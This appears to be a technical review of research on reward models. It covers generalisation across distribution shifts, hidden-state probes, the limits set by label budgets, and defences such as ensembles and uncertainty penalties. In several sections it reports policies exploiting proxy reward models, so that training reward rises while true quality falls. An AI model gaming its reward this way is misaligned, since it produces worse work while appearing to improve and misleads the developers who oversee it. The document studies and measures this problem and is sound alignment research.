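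| Yang and colleagues | 8,000 to 400,000 | One answer | Reward model | Reward model |

The most important difference is probably the text the model processes before its hidden state is read. Maiya and colleagues' prompt makes the model compare the two answers on a named quality before the probe reads the state. Yang and colleagues' frozen head reads the state after a single answer, without any instruction to judge it. Yang and colleagues' labels also mix preferences from many sources, whereas each of Maiya and colleagues' datasets has a narrow task that the prompt describes. Galatolo and Beloucif also say that Maiya and colleagues' method requires tuned models, while their own also works on pretrained ones.

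A further test could put Unified-Feedback's pairs into a comparison prompt and fit a probe with several different numbers of labels to see whether the probe's performance ceiling rises. If it does, the limit comes from how the frozen model processes the answers rather than from what it learned in training. Scoring this way would take more compute, because the model would have to process every pair of answers instead of every answer.

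### Shifts designed to expose the wrong rule

A reward model can transfer well to a distant topic and still have learned a bad rule. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 69 distribution shifts, using reward models with up to 30 billion parameters from the LLaMA family. Each shift pairs a source dataset, which supplies the labels, with a target dataset for testing. Some shifts are large changes of topic, such as from programming to history. Others test for a particular mistake. In one, the better answer is always the shorter one in the source dataset and the longer one in the target.

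The 30-billion-parameter model transferred well across the large shifts. After LoRA training on Python problems, it chose the better answer to questions on US history 84% of the time. It transferred less well across the probing shifts. After training on ordinary instructions, it preferred plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

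Across all the targets, the reward model was right 66% of the time. It agreed 70% of the time with a rule that does not check whether an answer follows instructions and simply picks the one that is more predictable for the pretrained model. Clymer and colleagues considered whether the reward model had learned this rule from the labels, since the better answer in the source data was usually the more predictable one. But the rule's accuracy on a source dataset was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how often the reward model repeated the rule's mistakes. They suggest instead that whatever is common in pretraining text is more prominent in the model, though they call the evidence weak.

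They then compared ways of fitting the predictor, on 15 of the hardest shifts. Their measure is

(accuracy on the target − accuracy of the less-surprising rule) / accuracy after training on target labels.

If the three accuracies are 70%, 55% and 90%, the gain is 17%. Matching a predictor trained on the target would have given an average gain of 48%. Mass mean shift takes the direction from the average hidden state of worse answers to that of better ones.

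| Method | Accuracy, same dataset for fitting and testing | Gain on the 15 shifts | Gain on large shifts | Gain on probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| CCS | 53% | 4% | −20% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 50% | −1% | −24% | 8% |

Clymer and colleagues conclude that reading internal representations generalises better than fine-tuning. But they chose the 15 shifts partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them, which biases the comparison against LoRA and makes the advantage look larger than it is. Across all the large shifts, the two leading methods tied.

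Random guessing also gained 8% on the probing shifts, because the less-surprising rule is often wrong there. LoRA therefore did barely better than guessing on those shifts, and mass mean shift did only modestly better. CCS had the highest gain but was hardly better than chance even on familiar cases, so it probably did well mainly by not following the rule.

No method was consistently best, and mass mean shift was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. These models are from 2023, and current ones may follow instructions well enough to avoid some of the mistakes. But a more capable model doesn't remove the harder problem of choosing between rules that agree on all the labelled cases.

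### Learning from several domains at once

If one set of labels can't show which features will transfer, labels from several domains might. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains a reward model so that it works when it moves to a new domain. The method has two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, a language model trains on example answers from one domain. Each answer's weight is exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is a constant. With β = 1, an answer that scores 1 point higher counts 2.7 times as much.
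2. In the outer loop, the trained language model ranks labelled pairs from the same domain. The method then adjusts the reward model so that the inner loop would have produced a better ranking.

The outer loop repeats this over many domains. For a new domain, only the inner loop runs, so it needs example answers but no preference labels.

Jia tested the method with an 11-billion-parameter model, Flan-T5 XXL, on four kinds of Amazon review and 18 Reddit communities, holding out some domains each time. The resulting language models ranked 86% of held-out pairs correctly for reviews and 75% for Reddit. GPT-4 compared the models' Reddit answers with the ones people had preferred. The models won 67% of the time, averaged over the six groups of communities. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on all the other domains, won 60%, and models trained on example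 answers alone won 55%.

This test mainly changes the topic. Reddit users vote on the answers in both a cooking forum and a physics forum, and what they reward may not differ much between the two. Jia also chose the final reward model by its accuracy on evaluation sets with preference labels. If those sets came from the new domain, their labels should count toward the number of labels used.

The method needs fewer labels in the new domain because it uses many labels from other domains, much as shared reward features reduce the number of labels needed from each new person. It suits an organisation that already has preference data on many topics better than a community that has none.

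### Which qualities survive reward training

Huo and colleagues fitted probes to finished reward models and tested them separately for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate tests help show which qualities a reward model could use on unfamiliar answers, which a single accuracy figure doesn't. Each test has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training labels and about 1,000 test examples. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. Huo and colleagues attribute this to training data that cover some qualities better than others or to training methods that balance them poorly.

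Some of the scores look like those of a classifier that gives every text the same label. Five reward models all scored 90.9% on complexity, and two unrelated models both scored 54.5% on harmlessness. On a harder harmlessness test with three labels, one of those two scored 45.5%, which is 100% minus 54.5%. If so, the earlier result for UltraRM-13B, one of the two models at 54.5%, shows only that the classifier learned nothing from the model's hidden states. That would still be evidence that harmlessness was hard to read from them, but the model's helpfulness score could not be accepted without further checking.

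Among models based on Llama 3 8B, the general model scored 77.1% on harmlessness, an ordinary reward model 83.2%, and a reward model from Yang and colleagues' project 82.0%. Reward training raised the score in both cases, and the project's method of preserving hidden states gave no extra benefit. Fine-tuning can therefore add or remove information that a classifier reads from the hidden states, presumably depending on what the training labels cover.

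Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models, used each to train a language model, and compared the results with the probing scores. The correlation was above 0.8 for each quality. But the reward models differed mainly in their number of labels, from 50,000 to 400,000. More labels could improve both the probing scores and the language models, which would produce the correlation even if the probing scores had no predictive value beyond reflecting the number of labels.

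### Answers chosen for their scores

These tests cover changes of topic, task, benchmark and wording. The people and models that produced the test answers were not trying to raise the score of the predictor being tested. Even LLMBar's misleading answers target weaknesses that many judges share. Searching for high-scoring answers produces a different kind of shift, because it favours answers that this particular predictor overrates. Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used to train another model must generalise well in the worst case, but the accuracies they report are averages.

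Huo and colleagues tested a way to detect unfamiliar answers during reinforcement learning. They clustered the hidden states of validation examples for each of the six qualities, then ignored the reward for any answer whose hidden state lay too far from every cluster. The resulting model beat its starting point on 62.5% of prompts, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. These figures come from a single training run.

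The filter needs no new preference labels, although the clusters rely on examples already labelled for each quality. The filter cannot catch an overrated answer whose hidden state lies close to a cluster, and a policy trained hard enough to raise its reward might learn to write such answers.

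## What happens when the predictor is optimised against

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the usual way to measure over-optimisation. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model, and always labelled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

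### How gold reward rises and falls

As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between proxies. With a larger α, optimisation brings more gold reward at first, and with a larger β, the gains end sooner. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or about best-of-150) and returns to its starting value at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted their later results up to n = 60,000.

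Larger proxies had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same change in reward, so the two methods need different divergence budgets. A penalty on divergence did not raise the gold reward for a given divergence. It worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. To check whether the small datasets gave too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on the same data for four passes instead of one. This did not change the gold score, whereas a single pass through four times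 as much data improved it substantially.

The threshold probably doesn't apply to every kind of predictor. It comes from fine-tuned models in the GPT-3 family, and several of the probes described earlier beat chance with 500 labels. But most of those probes only had to rank existing answers, which is an easier test.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related method. With a loose limit on divergence from the starting model, the models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this. How accurately a model ranked the preference pairs barely predicted the quality of its own summaries. Someone training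 on thousands of pairs labelled by a probe could therefore make the model worse by adding more pairs, even if the labels stay equally accurate.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but could not find a clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model of the problem.

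In their model there is a large universe of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which answers will suit the prompt. The starting policy picks a suitable answer without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The optimised policy sees the labels and may diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats. Its gain, meaning its expected gold reward minus μ, satisfies

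gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

1. **The divergence budget.** Under the starting policy, the chosen answer's reward has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by K nats. Here it gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K).
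2. **The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Any other answer has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels turn out to be, so choosing it gains nothing. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of N normal variables is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean. Counting the option of gaining nothing as one more candidate gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

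Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get reasonably close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals the whole ranking of those answers if the labels contain no errors. The gain is then at least a constant times σ√(min(K, log(p√(2M)))). When both K and p√(2M) are very large, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most √2. Random labelling errors reduce the constant but don't change the form of the result.

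The table shows the upper limit for two label budgets. The label term is log(1 + 2pM), and the fourth column gives the best-of-n selection that uses the same number of nats.

| p | Labels | Label term | Matching best-of-n | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.7 nats | about 4 | 1.2σ |
| 0.01 | 500 | 2.4 nats | about 29 | 2.2σ |
| 0.1 | 500 | 4.6 nats | about 270 | 3.0σ |
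| 0.001 | 50,000 | 4.6 nats | about 270 | 3.0σ |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 6.9 nats | about 2,700 | 3.7σ |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 9.2 nats | about 27,000 | 4.3σ |

At p = 0.01, 500 comparisons involve up to 1,000 answers, about 10 of which suit any given prompt. In this model, searching more than about 29 candidates then doesn't help. Using a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by only 70%, from 2.2σ to 3.7σ.

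These figures are upper bounds, and a real predictor may fall far short of them. The lower bound is guaranteed only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which takes 80,000 comparisons at p = 0.01. The upper bound also doesn't imply that gold reward will fall once the budget exceeds the label term. In the model, the best proxy is the expected reward given the labels, and optimising it harder never lowers gold reward. Gold reward falls when a proxy is wrong about answers for which it has little information.

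### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model and built proxies on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset and paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained all of each proxy's weights in one pass through the data. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts. For many values of n, they selected the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n, and they recorded the highest gold reward across all values of n.

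They then fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to ten proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. R² (the share of the variation the curve explains) was 0.992 for the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n selection, and ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method. The lower values came from noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that imitates reinforcement learning, although they did not train a policy.

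The data clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, which had R² values of 0.571 and 0.803 in the first setting. They don't settle whether gains follow log M or √(log M). Log M had an R² of 0.990 in the same setting and fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √(log M) is almost linear in log M over that range. With either curve, later labels add much less than earlier ones.

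The error-free results show no sign of Gao and colleagues' threshold. About three of the ten proxies had around 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and if those had all gained the same amount, an otherwise perfect fit would have had an R² of about 0.96. The fits with noisy labels were no better than that, so gains could still be flat at first when labels are noisy, as human labels are.

The low end of the curve may not be a reliable guide for someone with a few hundred labels. The 600 comparisons came from only two prompts and gave the proxy a single training update. A real annotator would probably spread 600 comparisons over hundreds of prompts, and might train for longer. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best n, but in practice nobody can see exactly where the peak is. Gold rewards in the four prompts they examined had a longer tail on the side of bad answers, and a normal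 curve fitted to such rewards is likely to exaggerate how good the best of many answers is.

### What a pretrained representation could add

Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in this experiment, because none of the test answers appeared in any comparison and the theory treats such answers as carrying no information. The proxies still gained because labels carry over to answers with similar hidden states. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, so the formula can account for some of this effect. But they don't estimate p, and the fit tests only the shape of the curve. The theory therefore leaves out most of what a pretrained representation might contribute.

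The ceiling in the table above depends only on the product pM, so 500 labels at p = 0.1 allow the same gain as 50,000 at p = 0.001. A representation that let each label inform a hundred times as many answers would raise the ceiling as much as collecting a hundred times as many labels.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies best-of-n selection, makes the opposite assumption, that the true reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Choosing the best of N answers then gains σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, which is at most σ√(2 log N). This limit does not depend on the number of labels, which matters only for estimating the weights. Suppose a probe's scores explain half the variance in the true scores, which corresponds to choosing the better answer in 75% of pairs when labels are error-free. Picking the best of 2,700 answers with this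 probe gains 0.71 × 3.5σ, or about 2.5σ, which is above the 2.2σ ceiling for 500 labels at p = 0.01. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe reached 75% accuracy with 500 labels on Nectar, but not on HH-RLHF.

This second model is too optimistic in another way, because gold reward never falls in it. Gao and colleagues prove something similar for a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent normal noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, however hard one optimises. Because they saw gold reward fall, they infer that the proxies made worse errors on unusual answers than on ordinary ones. They suggest that a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher, which is right for its training data but wrong for extremely long answers.

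An experiment could measure what the representation adds by training predictors on the same 50 to 5,000 comparisons, each from a different prompt, and then optimising against those predictors on new prompts.

- One predictor would be a linear probe on a frozen pretrained model.
- A second would be the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights, whose hidden states reflect the text but nothing learned from pretraining.
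- A third would fine-tune the pretrained model.

At the same number of labels, the difference in peak gold reward between the first two would be the contribution of pretraining. Repeating this with checkpoints from several stages of pretraining would show whether better representations raise the whole curve or make it steeper. The question can't be answered from Aouad and colleagues' proxies, because all of them were pretrained and none had its hidden states held fixed.

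### Why a weak predictor may show less exploitation

Fewer labels led to less visible exploitation in one study, the opposite of what one might expect. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data with one trained on 2% of it, or 1,525 comparisons. Both used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The model trained on all the data picked the preferred answer in 62% of test pairs, and the other did so in 53%. Zhai and colleagues then used each for reinforcement learning on questions from two new domains, a baking forum and a forum about academic life. A separate preference model, trained on data from such forums, graded the answers.

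The policy trained against the full-data reward model exploited it, earning more training reward while its answers got worse. The policy trained against the 2% model ended up with better grades. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the weaker reward model couldn't optimise the policy effectively. The full-data model's accuracy is 12 points above chance and the 2% model's is 3 points above, which fits this explanation. If errors were normally distributed, the same search would yield about a quarter as much true improvement with the weaker model, so the policy would have little improvement to lose.

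Zhai and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The 2% policy may also have started from a different model, since their other 2% experiments fine-tuned the starting model on 2% of the preferred answers. Measuring how far each policy diverged would help, because if both diverged equally and only one got worse, a lack of signal would not be enough to explain the difference.

A reward model that isn't exploited can still fail to improve the policy. On summaries of forum posts, a reward model trained on 2% of the data (1,850 comparisons) was 57% accurate. The policy trained against it scored 1.82, compared with 2.78 for one trained against a full-data reward model and 1.93 for a model with no reward training. Its scores also varied much more from run to run. A developer who watched only for a fall in quality could mistake such a reward model for a safe one.

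Exploitation probably doesn't shrink steadily as labels increase. With very few labels, gold reward hardly changes during optimisation. With somewhat more, it rises and then falls, and with many, it peaks later and higher. The same predictor can also behave differently under different kinds of optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

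### Ensembles of reward models

Most defences try to detect answers the predictor knows little about and lower their scores. (Yang and colleagues' text loss, which changes the hidden states instead, also reduces over-optimisation.) An ensemble does this by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five, which differed only in their random starting heads and in the order of the training data. They combined the scores in three ways:

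- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a constant times the variance.

Suppose the five models score answer A at 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score answer B at 1.5. A has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1.5, because one model greatly overrates it. B has the higher minimum score, 1.5 against 1, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 1.5 against about 0.5.

In the main test, the reward models had 44 million parameters, the gold model had 7 billion and the training set had 46,000 prompts. When used to select the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. Neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimisation in either case, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. Four or five members worked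 noticeably better than three.

Ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. The cautious rules delayed the fall in gold reward, but preventing the fall also required a small penalty on divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. Ensembles also helped with smaller training sets, so their benefit doesn't depend on having many labels.

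Running five large reward models takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead put three linear heads on one shared model and used the lowest of their scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, this gave about the same gold reward as three separate reward models and avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. It also needed one pass through the data, compared with three for the separate models. The evidence comes from one dataset of instructions, and they acknowledge that earlier work on summaries found that disagreement between heads on a shared model was only weakly related to actual error.

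For linear probes on a frozen model, different random starts are not enough to make the heads of an ensemble disagree. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best solution, so heads fitted to the same labels end up identical. One remedy is to give each head a different random sample of the labels. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison from ETH Zurich, instead trains ensembles of small heads with a penalty for moving away from each head's own random starting weights. Where the labels provide no information, the heads keep their starting weights and so disagree, which is desirable for a predictor fitted to 500 labels.

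### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty estimate, using only its final hidden states. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of an answer with hidden state e as

U = b × √(eᵀ D⁻¹ e), where D is λI plus the sum of h hᵀ over the hidden states h of all labelled answers.

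Here b sets the overall scale, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose λ is 1 and 99 labelled answers have hidden states of length 1 along one direction, with no component along a second. D is then 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. A new answer whose hidden state has length 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1b if that state lies along the first direction and b if it lies along the second. U is the same idea as the margin in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate. It takes little compute because D⁻¹ is computed only once. The proof that U bounds the error assumes an infinitely wide network.

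The formula can overstate what the labels cover because it adds up the hidden states of single answers, whereas a comparison gives information only about the difference between two. If every labelled answer were polite, politeness would count as well covered even though we couldn't learn from the labels how much people value it. Adding up the differences instead would avoid this. With 500 comparisons, the labelled answers also don't cover most directions, and along those the uncertainty depends entirely on λ, which the builder has to choose.

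Zhang and colleagues first checked the estimate, U, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. During reinforcement learning, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. It tracked the gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, and adding two more of these models didn't help.

They then used the uncertainty estimate in training in two ways. The simpler method lowers each answer's reward according to how uncertain it is. The other, AdvPO, finds the plausible head weights under which the policy's answers score worst on average relative to a set of reference answers, and trains the policy to score well under those weights. AdvPO is less pessimistic because errors can cancel across answers. If half of a policy's answers lie in one direction along an unlabelled feature and half lie equally far in the other, the weight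 on that feature doesn't affect the average score, so AdvPO subtracts nothing, while the simpler method penalises every answer.

For the final comparison, reward models were trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human annotators judged the answers together. The table gives the first method's win rate minus its loss rate across prompts, in percentage points.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
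|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against ordinary reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +20 |
| Penalty on each answer, against three 3B reward models | +8.5 | +38 |
| AdvPO, against ordinary reinforcement learning | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO, against reinforcement learning with reference answers | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference answers | +6 | +57 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's lead seems to come from the reference answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning narrows the gap from 57 points to 16 when it uses them too, and AdvPO does far worse without them. The fourth row is therefore the fairest measure of what uncertainty adds. The HH-RLHF figures are in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts. If so, a lead of 6.5 points is only slightly more than one standard error.

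### Bayesian heads

A Bayesian head keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one best set. The usual shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which finds the best-fitting weights and then treats the uncertainty around them as a normal distribution. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would make them fit the labels much worse. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies this approximation to the LoRA weights of a fine-tuned reward model and uses the result in best-of-n selection.

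For a linear probe, the calculation needs only the Fisher information matrix described earlier and the ridge penalty. If H is their sum and x is the difference between two hidden states, the variance of the predicted gap is xᵀ H⁻¹ x. Suppose the gap is 2, which would normally give a predicted preference of 88%. If the variance is 10, a standard approximation divides the gap by √(1 + π × 10/8), or about 2.2, and the prediction drops to 71%. A probe fitted to few labels would make many such cautious predictions. Protecting a search also requires lowering the scores of uncertain answers, because a modest prediction can still be the highest available.

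*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to examples in a prompt. Its reward model infers a distribution over rewards from a few such examples, so it needs no further training for a new preference. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates in policy training, which come from either an ensemble or a prompted language model.

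These methods differ in so many details that it is hard to tell which parts help. *RewardUQ* compared several of them on equal terms, including ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA models and Bayesian heads, and found that none was always best. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, though that tuning already required many thousands of labels. The comparison covers only accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show which method is most robust to optimisation.

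### Mistakes that every member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the gap between the gold reward and its best achievable value shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so four times as many members would roughly halve the gap. If the members share a bias, adding more doesn't remove it, and the policy instead approaches the one that is best for the biased average. Reward models built on the same pretrained model are likely to share some errors, and models fitted to the same 500 labels probably share more.

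Uncertainty estimates also miss flaws that usually fool the annotators. The labels can still cover the direction of such a flaw well, so the heads agree, the uncertainty is low and no penalty applies. Experiments with a gold model can't detect this problem, and Gao and colleagues name this inability as the main limitation of their study. The gains that Coste and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues measured therefore concern only errors in learning from the labels.

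Keeping a policy close to its starting point while it trains on a fixed dataset can increase exploitation of the reward when the policy later trains on its own answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case of this in reasoning models, although developers often assume that such caution makes later training safer. The exploitation occurred when the policy produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from.

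Fresh labels on the optimised policy's own answers avoid some of these problems. Gao and colleagues calculate from their reinforcement learning formula that retraining the reward model in k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward. This assumes that the reward model is equally good in every round, which is unlikely when 500 labels must cover all the rounds. Even so, a builder could hold back 100 labels and ask people to compare the best of 4 answers with the best of 29. The result would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a large improvement or decline but not a small one. The builder could then use those labels in the next round of training.

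## Using a model's own hidden states as a training reward

In most of the experiments above, the reward comes from a second model that reads the policy's answers. A small probe on the policy's own hidden states could supply the reward with less compute. Hidden states can predict at least three things that are easy to confuse: how likely the model is to succeed, which tasks it tends to choose, and which answers people would prefer.

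### What a policy's hidden states predict

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict expected reward from a model's hidden states. In their experiments, expected reward is the chance that the model's finished answer will be correct. Fewer than 1% of a hidden state's entries, which they call value neurons, predicted this about as well as all the entries did. Before the model had written anything, predictions from value neurons could be used to rank problems by how likely the model was to solve them. When one problem in a pair would be solved and the other failed, this ranking was right 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by problem length was right 62% of the time. By the end of the answer, the figure for value neurons was mostly above 80%.

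Other entries predicted the change in expected reward from one paragraph to the next, known as the reward-prediction error. If the chance of a correct answer is 30% before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error is +0.5. Xu and colleagues call these entries dopamine neurons, after brain cells whose activity tracks similar errors. They also used a probe for this error to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph. With this method, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when the model rated its own candidates.

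Zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on MATH500 from 75% to an average of 20%, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward.

Fine-tuning on feedback may also leave traces of what the feedback rewarded. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024) describes probes that measure this in models with 70 million to about 2 billion parameters. In one task, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues rewarded models for continuing film reviews with positive words, using people's ratings of each word. They compared the activations for sentences such as "That movie was great" and "That movie was okay", using sparse features from the layers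 that fine-tuning had changed most. They took the distance between the two sentences' activations as the strength of the learned feedback, fitted a probe to these distances, and checked its estimates against the true ratings.

Marks and colleagues take the sign of the distance from the dataset, positive for "great" and negative for "awful", so the activations determine only its size. A model that had never received the feedback would also represent the two sentences differently, so the comparison needs that model's distances as a baseline.

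In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), Gemma 3 27B chose between pairs of tasks to carry out, with about 15 comparisons for each of 10,000 tasks. It favoured maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the model's reply predicted its choice in 77% of new pairs. The probe's scores correlated at 0.86 with scores fitted to the choices, and at 0.82 on topics left out of the fitting.

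With a prompt saying that it hated cheese, Gemma chose tasks about cheese less often, and the probe scored them lower. But for a prompted character who enjoys cruelty, the probe's scores correlated at −0.16 with the choices. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, and only on pairs where the model was already undecided.

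Expected reward, the model's preferences and people's preferences can all differ. Gemma may readily choose a hard maths problem that it will probably get wrong, and a user may still prefer one wrong answer to another because its working is clearer. The task probe couldn't tell those answers apart because it reads the model's state before the reply begins, so every reply to the same prompt gets the same score. To predict people's preferences, a probe needs labels from people or a substitute for them. The labels in the three training experiments below come from larger language models or automatic tests, so none of the experiments directly shows how well such a reward captures what people want.

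### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal representations of AI models. The method uses four probes. The first finds text that contains a checkable claim, the second estimates the probability that each claim is false, the third estimates whether a correction fixes an error, and the fourth estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

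Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, supplied the labels. It checked each claim twice using web search, and Prasad and colleagues kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. They labelled about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers, then trained the two reward probes on 489,260 labelled corrections and 138,498 labelled retractions. The study therefore doesn't show that a few labels are enough.

The training loop works as follows.

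1. The policy answers a question, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the answer.
2. The probes flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 short replies in a separate context. Each reply keeps, withdraws or corrects the claim.
4. The frozen copy reads these replies, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. The original model also acts as a judge, so that unreadable or vague replies earn nothing or a small penalty.
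5. Reinforcement learning makes replies more likely if they scored above the average for the same claim.

A good correction earns about half as much again as a good retraction, because retractions are easier to learn. Keeping the claim earns nothing.

After 360 updates, Gemini checked the model's answers to new questions. The best version made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It inserted corrections as it wrote its answer, using the reward probes to help choose each one from 32 candidates. The next table breaks down this reduction, using averages over three runs.

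| Stage | False claims per answer | Fall, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting the errors that corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

Using the trained model without the probes would give only the 10%. The 35% comes from the model making fewer false claims later in an answer that already contains corrections. Even without this training, the original Gemma made 31% fewer false claims overall when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were placed in the text. Training and the choice among 32 candidates therefore account for about 27 of the 58 points.

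The last 13% is a net figure. The model corrected or retracted 3.1 false claims per answer, but it also changed or withdrew 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. It resolved most of the errors by retraction, so the reader learned that a claim was unreliable without learning the right answer.

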